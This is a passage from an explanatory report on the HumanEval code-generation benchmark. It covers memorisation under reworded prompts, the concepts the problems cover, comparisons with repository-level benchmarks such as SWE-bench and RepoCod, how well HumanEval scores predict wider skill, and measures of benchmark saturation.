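| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | 96.3% | 93.3% | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 95.7% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Average change for ten models, HumanEval | – | −1.1 points | −7.1 points | −11.8 points |
| Average change for ten models, LiveCodeBench | – | −0.4 points | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |

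Removing a requirement caused the largest drops in scores, but these drops are weak evidence about memorisation because the tests still check the missing requirement. A model can write a sensible program for the new docstring and still fail. In the altered `intersperse` problem, only the remaining example shows where the number should go.

The vaguer wording is a better test because the task stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 12 problems it had solved before and solved one it had failed, a split very unlikely by chance (exact sign test, p = 0.003). It scored 96.3% when the new docstrings kept the original function names, so its entire loss came from the versions with new names. A familiar name may prompt the model to recall a solution, but a name like `intersperse` also describes the task more exactly than `place_between`. GPT-5-mini lost most of its points even with the original names.

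Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt is one short docstring, averaging 231 characters. A LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, limits on the input values, format rules and examples with explanations. These parts repeat much of the same information, so if one becomes vague, the model can rely on the others.

With vaguer wording, models failed about 17% of the LiveCodeBench problems they had originally solved and 16% of the HumanEval ones. LiveCodeBench's average scores changed little because models also solved almost as many new problems as they lost, while on HumanEval they lost 2.5 problems for every one they gained. In one LiveCodeBench problem, replacing "currency" with "resource" turned a wrong program into a correct one. Akli and colleagues suggest that the original word had prompted a familiar but unsuitable method.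 Some of these changes may be accidental, because models gave only one greedy answer per prompt.

Scores can also drop when only the instructions around a problem change. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* added demands for JSON or XML output, an assigned persona and claims of urgency to unchanged HumanEval+ problems. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining all three lowered scores by 3 to 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4.1 was resistant to the effect, and o3-mini scored higher when it had to produce structured output. A drop of several points on altered problems can therefore come from a model's sensitivity to prompts, even if the model has memorised no solutions.

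### Newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether models have become less sensitive to small changes. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) altered prompts for open code models and found that most generalised well on basic code generation, though StarCoder showed signs of memorising the APPS benchmark. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs. After the researchers renamed the variables, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% and GPT-5.2 only 75.8%. Gemini 3 Pro's score shows that the renamed programs could still be followed, so GPT-5.2's much larger drop reflects the model rather than unclear programs.

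On HumanEval itself, vaguer wording lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by about 7 points each. That is more than the 3% to 4% relative drop for instruction-tuned models on EvoEval's reworded docstrings in 2024, but EvoEval's rewrites weren't meant to be vague. In Akli and colleagues' study, the strongest models lost about 8% of the problems they had solved, half the average for all ten models.

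These studies don't measure whether the much larger drops on harder problems have shrunk. The 20-point losses on HumanEval Pro and the 40-point gap on MHPP come from tests of 2024 models, and newer models may do far better on the same problems.

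## Comparisons with larger programming tasks

HumanEval's problems are self-contained, but programmers more often work inside an existing project, where new code has to use functions from other files and outside libraries without breaking what already works. They also track down bugs, clarify vague requests, and keep old code readable. HumanEval doesn't measure any of these skills, or the ability to program in languages other than Python.

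Some of these gaps appear only over time. Kadam cites SlopCodeBench, in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. HumanEval can't detect this because each problem ends after one answer.

### What the 164 problems cover

For *PythonSaga*, Yadav and colleagues had five postgraduate computer science students classify every HumanEval problem. Each student had at least three years' experience of Python and competitive programming, and they worked without internet access or a time limit. They rated each problem easy, medium or hard, and chose the most important concept for solving it from a list of 38. The table gives the average shares.

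| Level | Examples of concepts at this level | Share of HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Mathematics, conditions, built-in functions | about 78% |
| Intermediate | Sorting, recursion, stacks | 20.2% |
| Advanced | Trees, graphs, dynamic programming | 1.1% |

Five basic concepts accounted for 72.1% of the HumanEval problems: mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. Fourteen concepts did not appear, including object-oriented programming, linked lists, trees and graphs. By majority vote, 84.8% of the problems were easy, 14.6% were medium and one problem (0.6%) was hard.

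Assigning each problem a single concept understates the variety, since a problem that needs both sorting and arithmetic is counted under only one of them. The difficulty ratings also depend on who gives them. All five annotators agreed on only 39% of the problems, and contest programmers probably find more of the problems easy than beginners would. Neither point explains why some concepts are missing.

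Yadav and colleagues spread their benchmark's tasks evenly over the programming concepts, and GPT-4 solved 12.4% of them. The task format may have contributed to this low score. Their published example of a rewritten task calls for a program that reads user input and prints the answer, which doesn't suit tests that call a function and check its return value.

### Other programming languages

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates HumanEval into 18 more languages. For each language, a small program converts the function signature, the tests and any Python terms in the docstring. In the Perl version, for example, "dictionary" becomes "hash" and `True` becomes 1. The model writes the function body, so nobody has to translate the reference solutions. *MultiPL-E* leaves out three problems whose prompts contain Python helper functions.

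A newer version of Codex than the 2021 one solved 45.9% of the problems in Python and about 48% in JavaScript, a difference that could be due to chance. Its scores in C++, Scala and TypeScript were also close to its Python score, but it did reliably worse in the other 14 languages. Its Python score was therefore a fair guide to only a few other languages. InCoder did better in Python than in any other language, so its Python score was not a fair guide to any of them.

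Cassano and colleagues take Codex's JavaScript result as a sign that leaked Python solutions had little effect on its score, because the JavaScript problems were new. But a model might translate a memorised Python solution into JavaScript. Yang and colleagues later raised CodeLlama's Python score by training it only on HumanEval solutions written in C.

Scores in less common languages also depend on how the prompts are translated. Codex's score fell by 8 points when the Perl prompts didn't name the function's arguments, and by 3.1 points when the PHP prompts used a different comment style. *SwiftEval* (2025), a benchmark for the Swift language, cites a complaint that MultiPL-E's Julia prompts are inaccurate and unconventional.

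### Library calls and whole classes

Like HumanEval, BigCodeBench, published in June 2024, asks for single functions, but they have to use outside libraries. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes 1,140 tasks in which the model must combine several function calls. The model therefore has to know what each library offers and which arguments its functions take, whereas HumanEval's problems need only what comes with Python. Sharifloo and colleagues traced some failures on BigCodeBench to ambiguous tasks rather than to the libraries.

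*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more direct measure because it sorts functions from real projects by what they depend on. ChatGPT's pass@1 was 52.3% on 35 Python functions that use only built-in features, 15.4% on 28 that need Python's standard library, and 21.4% on 21 that need a third-party package. The groups are small and may differ in other ways, but the gap between the first two is more than three standard errors.

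*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on writing whole classes. A class combines data with functions, called methods, that share it, so one method may rely on a value that another has set. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts 467 methods in ClassEval's 100 classes, and 314 of those methods call other code in the same file.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 85.4% on single functions and 37.0% on ClassEval. We should expect a large gap even if the methods were no harder than HumanEval problems, because every method in a class has to work. If GPT-4 had an independent 85.4% chance of success on each method, and each class had the average of 4.67 methods, it would complete about 0.854^4.67, or 48%, of the classes. By this rough estimate, the need to make methods work together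 accounts for only about 11 of the 48 percentage points between the two scores. The 37.0% score dates from 2023, and *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) has since set out to build harder classes for newer models such as GPT-5.1.

### Functions inside a project

Yu, Zhang and colleagues examined the 100 most popular projects on GitHub in Python and in Java. More than 70% of the functions depended on something outside the language's built-in features and standard library. *DevEval* (2024) found almost the same share, 73.8%, in 500 projects, while HumanEval has no such functions.

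CoderEval's Python part has 230 functions from 43 projects. The evaluator replaces each original function with the model's version and runs the relevant tests. The original functions average 32 lines, compared with 7.8 for HumanEval's reference solutions. The next table gives pass@10 for three models in 2023.

| Model | HumanEval | CoderEval, all | CoderEval, standalone functions | CoderEval, dependent functions |
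|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 22.8% | 23.5% | 38.1% | 18.0% |
| PanGu-Coder 300M | 22.7% | 27.4% | 38.1% | 23.4% |
| ChatGPT | 73.0% | 30.0% | 47.6% | 23.4% |

ChatGPT led PanGu-Coder by 50 points on HumanEval but tied with it on functions that depend on other code in their project. The prompts contained only the function's signature and description, and even a model that programs well can't call a project's own helper function if it has never seen the name. The tie therefore doesn't show how well ChatGPT would have used the surrounding code, and it isn't strong evidence that HumanEval fails to predict practical skill.

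RepoCod, a 2024 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, has 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, and 58% of them depend on other code in the project. Tasks have more than 300 tests on average, written by the projects' developers. The researchers showed the model some of the project's code, chosen in one of three ways: a keyword search, a search by meaning, or taking the file that contains the function. The table compares each model's best RepoCod result with its HumanEval score from the HumanEval Pro study, published the same year.

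| Model | HumanEval | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.2% | 27.0% |

The model with the highest HumanEval score had the lowest RepoCod score, by about 7 points. RepoCod scores depend partly on the context a model is given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.4% with context from the keyword search and 19.8% with the current file. On tasks that depend on other project code, GPT-4o solved 14.6% when the search by meaning found none of the functions it needed, and 35.7% when it found all of them. GPT-4o still failed most tasks in the second group, so missing context explains only part of the difficulty.

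### From a function to a bug report

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also leaves out the function signature. The model receives an issue from GitHub, usually a bug report or a feature request, and the project's code. It must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The researchers started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the test files, and made at least one failing test pass.

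HumanEval/136 requires a function that returns the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` in place of either if it doesn't exist. A larger task, from the documentation generator Sphinx, is to fix a reported bug that formats a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on.

| | HumanEval/136 | Sphinx task | SWE-bench average |
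|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 40 words and three examples | Bug report with code that reproduces the error | 195 words |
| Existing code | The function's signature | Input of 1,558 lines, after someone had picked out the relevant code | 438,000 lines in 3,010 files |
| Change needed | One new function | A correction to one function | 32.8 lines, 3 functions, 1.7 files |
| Check | 12 tests of the new function | Tests with the setting on and off | 9.1 tests that the fix must turn from fail to pass, 121 tests in all |

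Models got both tasks wrong. Given a list with no negative numbers, Codex's program for HumanEval/136 sets the negatives to `None` and then tries to take their maximum, which crashes. A reader can find this mistake from the function alone. On the Sphinx task, a CodeLlama model that Jimenez and colleagues had fine-tuned for such work edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test with the setting off. The developers' fix checks the setting first, as a similar function in the same project already does. This fix needs no more Python than many HumanEval problems, but the programmer has to notice how the rest of the project handles the setting.

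Early scores on SWE-bench were close to zero. The HumanEval figures below come from Liu and colleagues for ChatGPT and from Xia and colleagues for the other two models.

| Model | HumanEval | SWE-bench | SWE-bench patches in a usable format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 0.2% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 1.3% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3% | 3.8% | 47% |

The set-up lowered these scores. Each model had one attempt and couldn't run any code. The files it was given came from a keyword search, which in almost half the tasks missed every file that needed a change. More than half the patches had the wrong format, so the evaluators couldn't apply them. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus just the lines that needed editing and 15 lines on either side, its score rose to 9.4%.

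The 80-point gaps of 2023 and 2024 reflect what models lacked then. Kadam notes that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. SWE-bench is also relatively simple for a repository-level benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) found that SWE-bench fixes change 1.7 files and 41 lines on average, compared with 3.3 files and 104 to 170 lines in two newer benchmarks.

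Scores were much lower on *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects tasks in many programming languages. In its February results, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python tasks and 15.0% of 60 Go tasks. Four other models also did worse in Go. Unlike MultiPL-E, *SWE-rebench V2* uses different tasks for each language, so the Go tasks may have been harder.

### Whether HumanEval scores predict wider skill

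HumanEval could leave out most of what larger programming tasks require and still predict which models will do best on them. Low scores on the larger tasks don't rule this out, because prediction depends on whether the models that score higher on HumanEval also score higher on those tasks.

The best evidence in HumanEval's favour comes from *TestGenEval* (2024), a benchmark in which models write unit tests for real projects. HumanEval scores correlated with the results more closely than scores on MMLU or on TestEval, another benchmark of test writing, though some models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, did better on HumanEval than their test writing would suggest. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench's easy problems.

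Evidence on debugging is more limited. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) compared five models that scored between 67% and 81% on HumanEval. All except DeepSeek-Coder ranked in the same relative order on DebugBench, a set of faulty programs to repair. If the two rankings were unrelated, at least four of the five models would still keep the same relative order 14% of the time (in 17 of the 120 possible orders).

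*Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked models by how often developers preferred their code suggestions. It compared this ranking with three fixed benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, but not with HumanEval. The correlation was at most 0.1 for most of the three. Because the comparison covered at most ten models, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

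Whether HumanEval predicts anything also depends on which models are in the comparison. CodeLlama 7B solved about a third of HumanEval's problems and at most 10.7% of RepoCod's tasks, and GPT-4o was far ahead of it on both. But among the three models that scored between 90% and 92% on HumanEval, the leader came last on RepoCod. Statisticians call this range restriction. If two scores have a correlation of r across all models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the original spread on the first score, the correlation within that group is

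r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.9, and HumanEval scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models but only 4 points among the strongest. Then u is 0.2, and the correlation among the strongest models is 0.38. The correlation falls, even though the link between the two abilities is the same, because HumanEval scores vary much less among the strongest models while other things that affect the wider score, such as how well a model handles long inputs, vary as much as before. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout, so the exact figure is only illustrative.

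Random error and training on HumanEval-style exercises can weaken the correlation further. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates HumanEval at 0.28 and SWE-bench at 0.53, and reports that models' HumanEval scores have become too close to tell the models apart.

*SwiftEval* found a correlation of 0.30 between model size and HumanEval score, compared with 0.50 for its own Swift tasks, and suggests that models had memorised HumanEval. Scores bunched near the top of the scale would also weaken the correlation, even without memorisation.

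### Whether higher scores made programmers faster

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with better benchmark scores help people more. The study recruited 263 people in the United States and kept the 243 who had completed at least one task and stayed active. About 80% were computer science students. Each participant had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as possible in an online editor, with no other resources.

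The 17 tasks included algorithmic problems from HumanEval, data manipulation, and changes to existing code. One group of 39 people worked without AI. Other groups had either autocomplete or a chat window, powered by CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 34B or GPT-3.5. One more group had a chat window with GPT-4o. The models didn't see the task description unless the participant typed it in.

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Participants with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster (p = 0.04), those with CodeLlama 34B were 64 seconds faster (p = 0.12), and those with GPT-4o were 60 seconds faster (p = 0.10). Those with CodeLlama 7B were 10 seconds slower. No group completed significantly more tasks than the people without AI.

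Mozannar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark scores lead to higher productivity, but not in proportion. Their main evidence is two comparisons between chat models.

| Comparison | HumanEval score (relative difference) | Time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B against 7B | 19% higher | 22.8% faster | 2.8% to 38.7% faster |
| GPT-3.5 against CodeLlama 34B | 85% higher | 8.3% faster | 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster |

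The much larger gain on HumanEval came with a smaller gain in speed, and speed did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. But each group had only about 25 to 39 people, and the two intervals in the table overlap heavily, so the study can't establish that the benefits level off. The comparison with GPT-4o is even weaker because the researchers added that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. The safest finding is that the weakest model didn't help and at least one better model did.

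The results by type of task raise more doubt about HumanEval. AI help cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% and for editing code by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer on algorithmic problems, the type that HumanEval consists of. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. People may have taken longer because explaining these short problems to a model and checking its answer took more time than writing the function.

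Programmers' preferences were no better as a guide to usefulness. They accepted only 5% of CodeLlama 34B's suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama 7B's, even though people worked faster with the larger model. This makes it harder to treat a ranking like Copilot Arena's as a measure of usefulness. All these results come from models from 2024 or earlier that answered questions or completed lines, so they may not apply to agents that carry out whole tasks.

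### The case for small tasks

Failures on HumanEval are easier to interpret than failures on SWE-bench because its problems are narrower. When a model fails a HumanEval problem, either its function is wrong or the problem has a faulty test or description. In 2023, a model could fail a SWE-bench task because the search missed the right file, the patch had the wrong format, or the model misunderstood the bug. HumanEval results are therefore easier to use for checking whether a change in training improved basic code writing.

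HumanEval is faster and cheaper to run than larger benchmarks. At the speed of OpenAI's example run, testing one program for each of the 164 problems takes about five seconds, although generating the programs takes longer. Jimenez and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 on only a quarter of SWE-bench in some experiments, and they published a 300-task subset for people with smaller budgets. Larger benchmarks also need a working copy of every project. For CoderEval, the researchers had to install the right version of Python and the right libraries separately for each of the 43 Python projects.

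This extra machinery creates new ways for a benchmark to go wrong. In SWE-bench, 32% of the issues from the plotting library matplotlib contain images, which a text-only model can't process. Larger benchmarks can also have faulty tests and incomplete prompts, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Pro. Larger tasks don't guarantee more precise scores. On the 60 Python tasks in *SWE-rebench V2*, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 24% to 48%, wider than the interval for any score on HumanEval.

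Low HumanEval scores are also more informative than high ones. A model that can't write a ten-line function from a clear description is unlikely to repair one inside a large project, so a low score can rule it out before anyone runs a larger test. A high score doesn't show whether the model can find the right file, use the project's existing code and avoid breaking anything else.

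## The record of scores: saturation and present use

The best published HumanEval scores rose from 28.8% in 2021 to about 97% in 2024, and they have hardly moved since.

| Year | Model | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex-12B | 28.8% | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Codex-S | 37.7% | OpenAI |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | OpenAI |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 88.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | *HumanEval Pro* study |
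| 2024 | o1-mini | 97.6% | *HumanEval Pro* study |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | Sharifloo and colleagues |
| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | Akli and colleagues |

These scores can't be read as a single trend because the test conditions changed from row to row. OpenAI averaged Codex-12B's results over many random samples, while the 88.4% and the 96.3% each come from one greedy answer per problem. Codex continued the prompt as plain text, but chat models answer it as a message. Developers reported the scores in the first three rows for their own models, and outside researchers reported the rest.

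GPT-4's two scores are 21 points apart, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the model under the same name. The lower one is still more than twice Codex-12B's, so differences in testing can't explain the early rise. But they could explain all the change in scores since 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 162 problems when Sharifloo and colleagues tested it and 157 when Akli and colleagues did. That five-problem difference is larger than the gap between o1-mini's score and either later score in the table.

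### What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and the top scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling, the study calls the benchmark stagnated, and scores may spread out again with a new kind of model.

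The definition doesn't depend on human performance or on a fixed score. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 95% and 98% would clearly separate two models. On HumanEval, the same scores differ by about five problems, too small a difference to be statistically significant with one sample per problem.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by an estimate of its standard error. For a benchmark with n items, the calculation is

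R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with n the largest ones would seem unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. Using √n treats HumanEval's 164 problems as if there were about 13. If the leading model solved 160 problems and the fifth solved 155, the saturation label would depend heavily on whether the formula used √n or n.

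| Effective number of problems | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the benchmark's size) | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 12.8 (√164, the study's choice) | 0.40 | 0.85 | High |
| 164 (ordinary standard error) | 1.42 | 0.13 | Low |

Even in the last row, the gap is only 1.42 standard errors, so the models are not statistically distinguishable although the label is "low".

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and *EvalSafetyGap* puts 14 of those in the top category. The ranking of benchmarks is more reliable than these counts. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the ordinary standard error, the ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The switch can only lower a benchmark's saturation index, so fewer than 29 would probably have had high or very high saturation.

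HumanEval is one of the 60 benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues name it in their introduction as one that saturated rapidly. The index can't confirm that a benchmark is near its ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 with leading scores of about 79%, which fits their description of stagnation better. HumanEval's scores are enough to show that it is near its ceiling, since the leading models are within a few problems of 100%.

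Akhtar and colleagues found that age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. HumanEval is fairly old and very small. But the finding about size is partly a result of the formula, which gives a smaller benchmark a higher saturation index even if the scores are the same. They also found that keeping test data private gave no clear protection, but this is weak evidence against private tests because only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

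### The last five problems

A model that scores 97% on HumanEval fails about five problems. With one sample per problem, even a model with a perfect score would lead it by only five, one fewer than the exact test requires for a significant difference. Drawing more samples would make the comparison more precise, but it would still depend on the same few exercises.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this loss of information with a simple model. Each item has a difficulty θ and an exposure z between 0 and 1, which measures how predictable the item has become through leaks or through training aimed at the benchmark. If the best models have capability c, the item's power to tell them apart is

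φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where φ is a function that peaks at zero. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty matches the models' capability. As c rises, the easy items stop contributing, and most of the remaining information comes from the hardest ones. Items that are far too hard contribute nothing either. HumanEval/132, which all six models in Sharifloo and colleagues' test failed, didn't help to rank them.

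Esposito and Zhang's model explains why most of HumanEval's 164 problems no longer help distinguish the strongest language models, but it overstates how useful the rest are. They expect hard items to leak less often than easy ones because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer people circulate them. OpenAI published all of HumanEval's problems together, so the hard ones have been just as available for copying.

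The statistical model also doesn't account for faulty problems. A problem may stay unsolved because its docstring is misleading or its tests assume an unusual reading. If one language model passes it and another fails, the first may be better at programming, may have happened to match the intended reading, or may have had the answer in its training data. Faulty problems are a small share of the 164 but could easily make up much of the last five left unsolved. Before ranking two models on those five, an evaluator would have to read each failed program and decide whether the failure was due to the model or the problem.

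Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is a sign of real progress if the benchmark validly tests a clearly defined ability. A score of 97% on HumanEval does show that a model can produce working answers to nearly all of a well-known set of short exercises, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar functions. GPT-4o, for instance, solved only about half of MHPP's harder short problems in 2024. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

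### Where HumanEval is still useful

Developers of the strongest models now emphasize other coding benchmarks over HumanEval. According to Kadam, benchmarks that test agents or work on whole repositories, such as Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, dominate the model releases of 2026. Some releases may still report HumanEval among their other results.

Researchers still use HumanEval for smaller models and new architectures, where saturation is not yet a problem. In 2026, for example, Fang and colleagues used it to compare their text generation method with others on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. Contamination is less of a concern in this comparison than in one between models from different developers, because all the methods ran on the same trained model and any leaked problems were available to each of them. The main weakness is statistical error, since their method solved only about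 four more problems than the next best.

HumanEval also takes little compute to run, which makes it a useful check during pretraining, when a model's score is still far from the ceiling. The tests' faults matter little if the developer only wants to know whether the score is rising. Small changes are hard to interpret, though, because a different random start alone can move the score by a point or more. Contamination is a more serious problem when the developer is comparing two sets of training data. If one set contains more copies of HumanEval, the model trained on it may score higher without being better at programming. The developer would need to search both sets for the problems first.

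Someone who compresses a model, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, can run HumanEval before and after to see what was lost. A large drop in this paired comparison is a clear warning, but the score may stay the same even if compression has damaged the model's handling of long inputs or large projects, which HumanEval doesn't test. The model might also still reproduce memorised solutions after losing more general ability. A loss of one or two problems is too small to detect without many samples.

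Other researchers reuse the problems in new experiments. *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) used the 164 HumanEval problems and 378 from MBPP as the opening requests in longer conversations. After the model wrote a function, it received up to nine requests to revise the code without changing what the function did. Three concerned appearance, such as removing comments, three structure, and three the underlying method, such as avoiding recursion. The instructions came from real conversations between developers and language models. Another model checked that each instruction made sense for the current code, and the original unit tests showed whether the function still worked.

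Correctness fell for all eight models, with drops ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. It is unclear from the abstract whether these drops are relative. If they are, and if a broken function stays broken, GPT-5 Nano broke about 2% of its working functions at each revision and Llama 3.1 8B about 12%. Requests to change the underlying method reduced correctness the most.

A saturated benchmark is useful for studying how models revise code. The model nearly always starts with a working function, so a later failure is probably due to the revision. Weak tests can still miss a bug that a revision introduces. The tests also limit which revisions can be requested. Guo and colleagues removed 11 of their 169 instructions because these would have changed the function's behaviour or conflicted with the tests, for instance by renaming the function.

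Contamination is harder to rule out. A model that remembers a solution may have more trouble revising it than its first answer suggests, so the results might not apply to ordinary code. Kadam's experiments on HumanEval+ give some reason for concern. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving generated code, such as asking the model to plan first or giving it warnings from a program that looks for faults in code. On the two models with the best initial scores, almost every technique lowered pass@1. The warnings lowered it by up to 9.94 points.

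The techniques had no such effect on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from contests held after all the models' training cutoffs, where no change in correctness exceeded the 95% margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and close to its ceiling for the strongest models. A technique that disturbs memorised answers would produce this pattern. The ceiling might also produce it, because the score of a model that already solves nearly every problem can fall much further than it can rise. Researchers who use HumanEval to study prompts or conversations should therefore repeat the experiment on newer problems before treating a drop as a general finding.

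### Saturation of the benchmarks that followed

HumanEval+ made the tests stricter but added no new problems. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 repository tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, was a much larger change, but models still saturated it in only about two years.

The evaluation company Vals AI ran nearly all the models on SWE-bench Verified with the same simple agent program, so its scores are easier to compare over time than HumanEval scores. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 76.4%. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

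The top five models scored between 95.4% and 97.0%, a spread of eight tasks out of 500. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives these scores a very high saturation index of 0.92. Changing the agent program can make a larger difference than changing the model. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with Vals AI's standard program and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex agent.

Vals AI also sorts the tasks by difficulty, which lets readers check Esposito and Zhang's argument about hard items. The table shows two earlier models and the two leaders.

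| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) | All 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 97.0% |

As expected, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost level on the easiest tasks but 24 points apart on the 42 that take one to four hours. Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5 ranks first overall but solved only about 38 of those 42 tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved them all. A difference of four tasks, all in DeepSeek V4 Pro's favor, has an exact p-value of 0.125. The hard tasks may contain most of the remaining information about the leaders, but there are too few of them to settle which model is better.

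Contamination and faulty tests had damaged SWE-bench Verified's reputation before scores reached their ceiling. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

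These faults make a score of 97% weaker evidence of skill. If more than 3% of the tasks have tests that reject reasonable solutions, a model can reach 97% only by matching what some of those tests happen to require. It could do so by luck or from clues in the project, but seeing the original fix in training would also help. OpenAI later estimated that SWE-bench Pro has many broken tasks too.

Many newer benchmarks are saturated too. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old in Akhtar and colleagues' study were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. A larger set of tasks helps somewhat. With one sample per problem, a significance test cannot distinguish a model that solves 97% of HumanEval from any better model, while on a 500-task benchmark this limit applies only to scores above 98.8%. If scores rose as fast as they did on SWE-bench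 Verified in 2026, models would use up the extra room in a few months at most.
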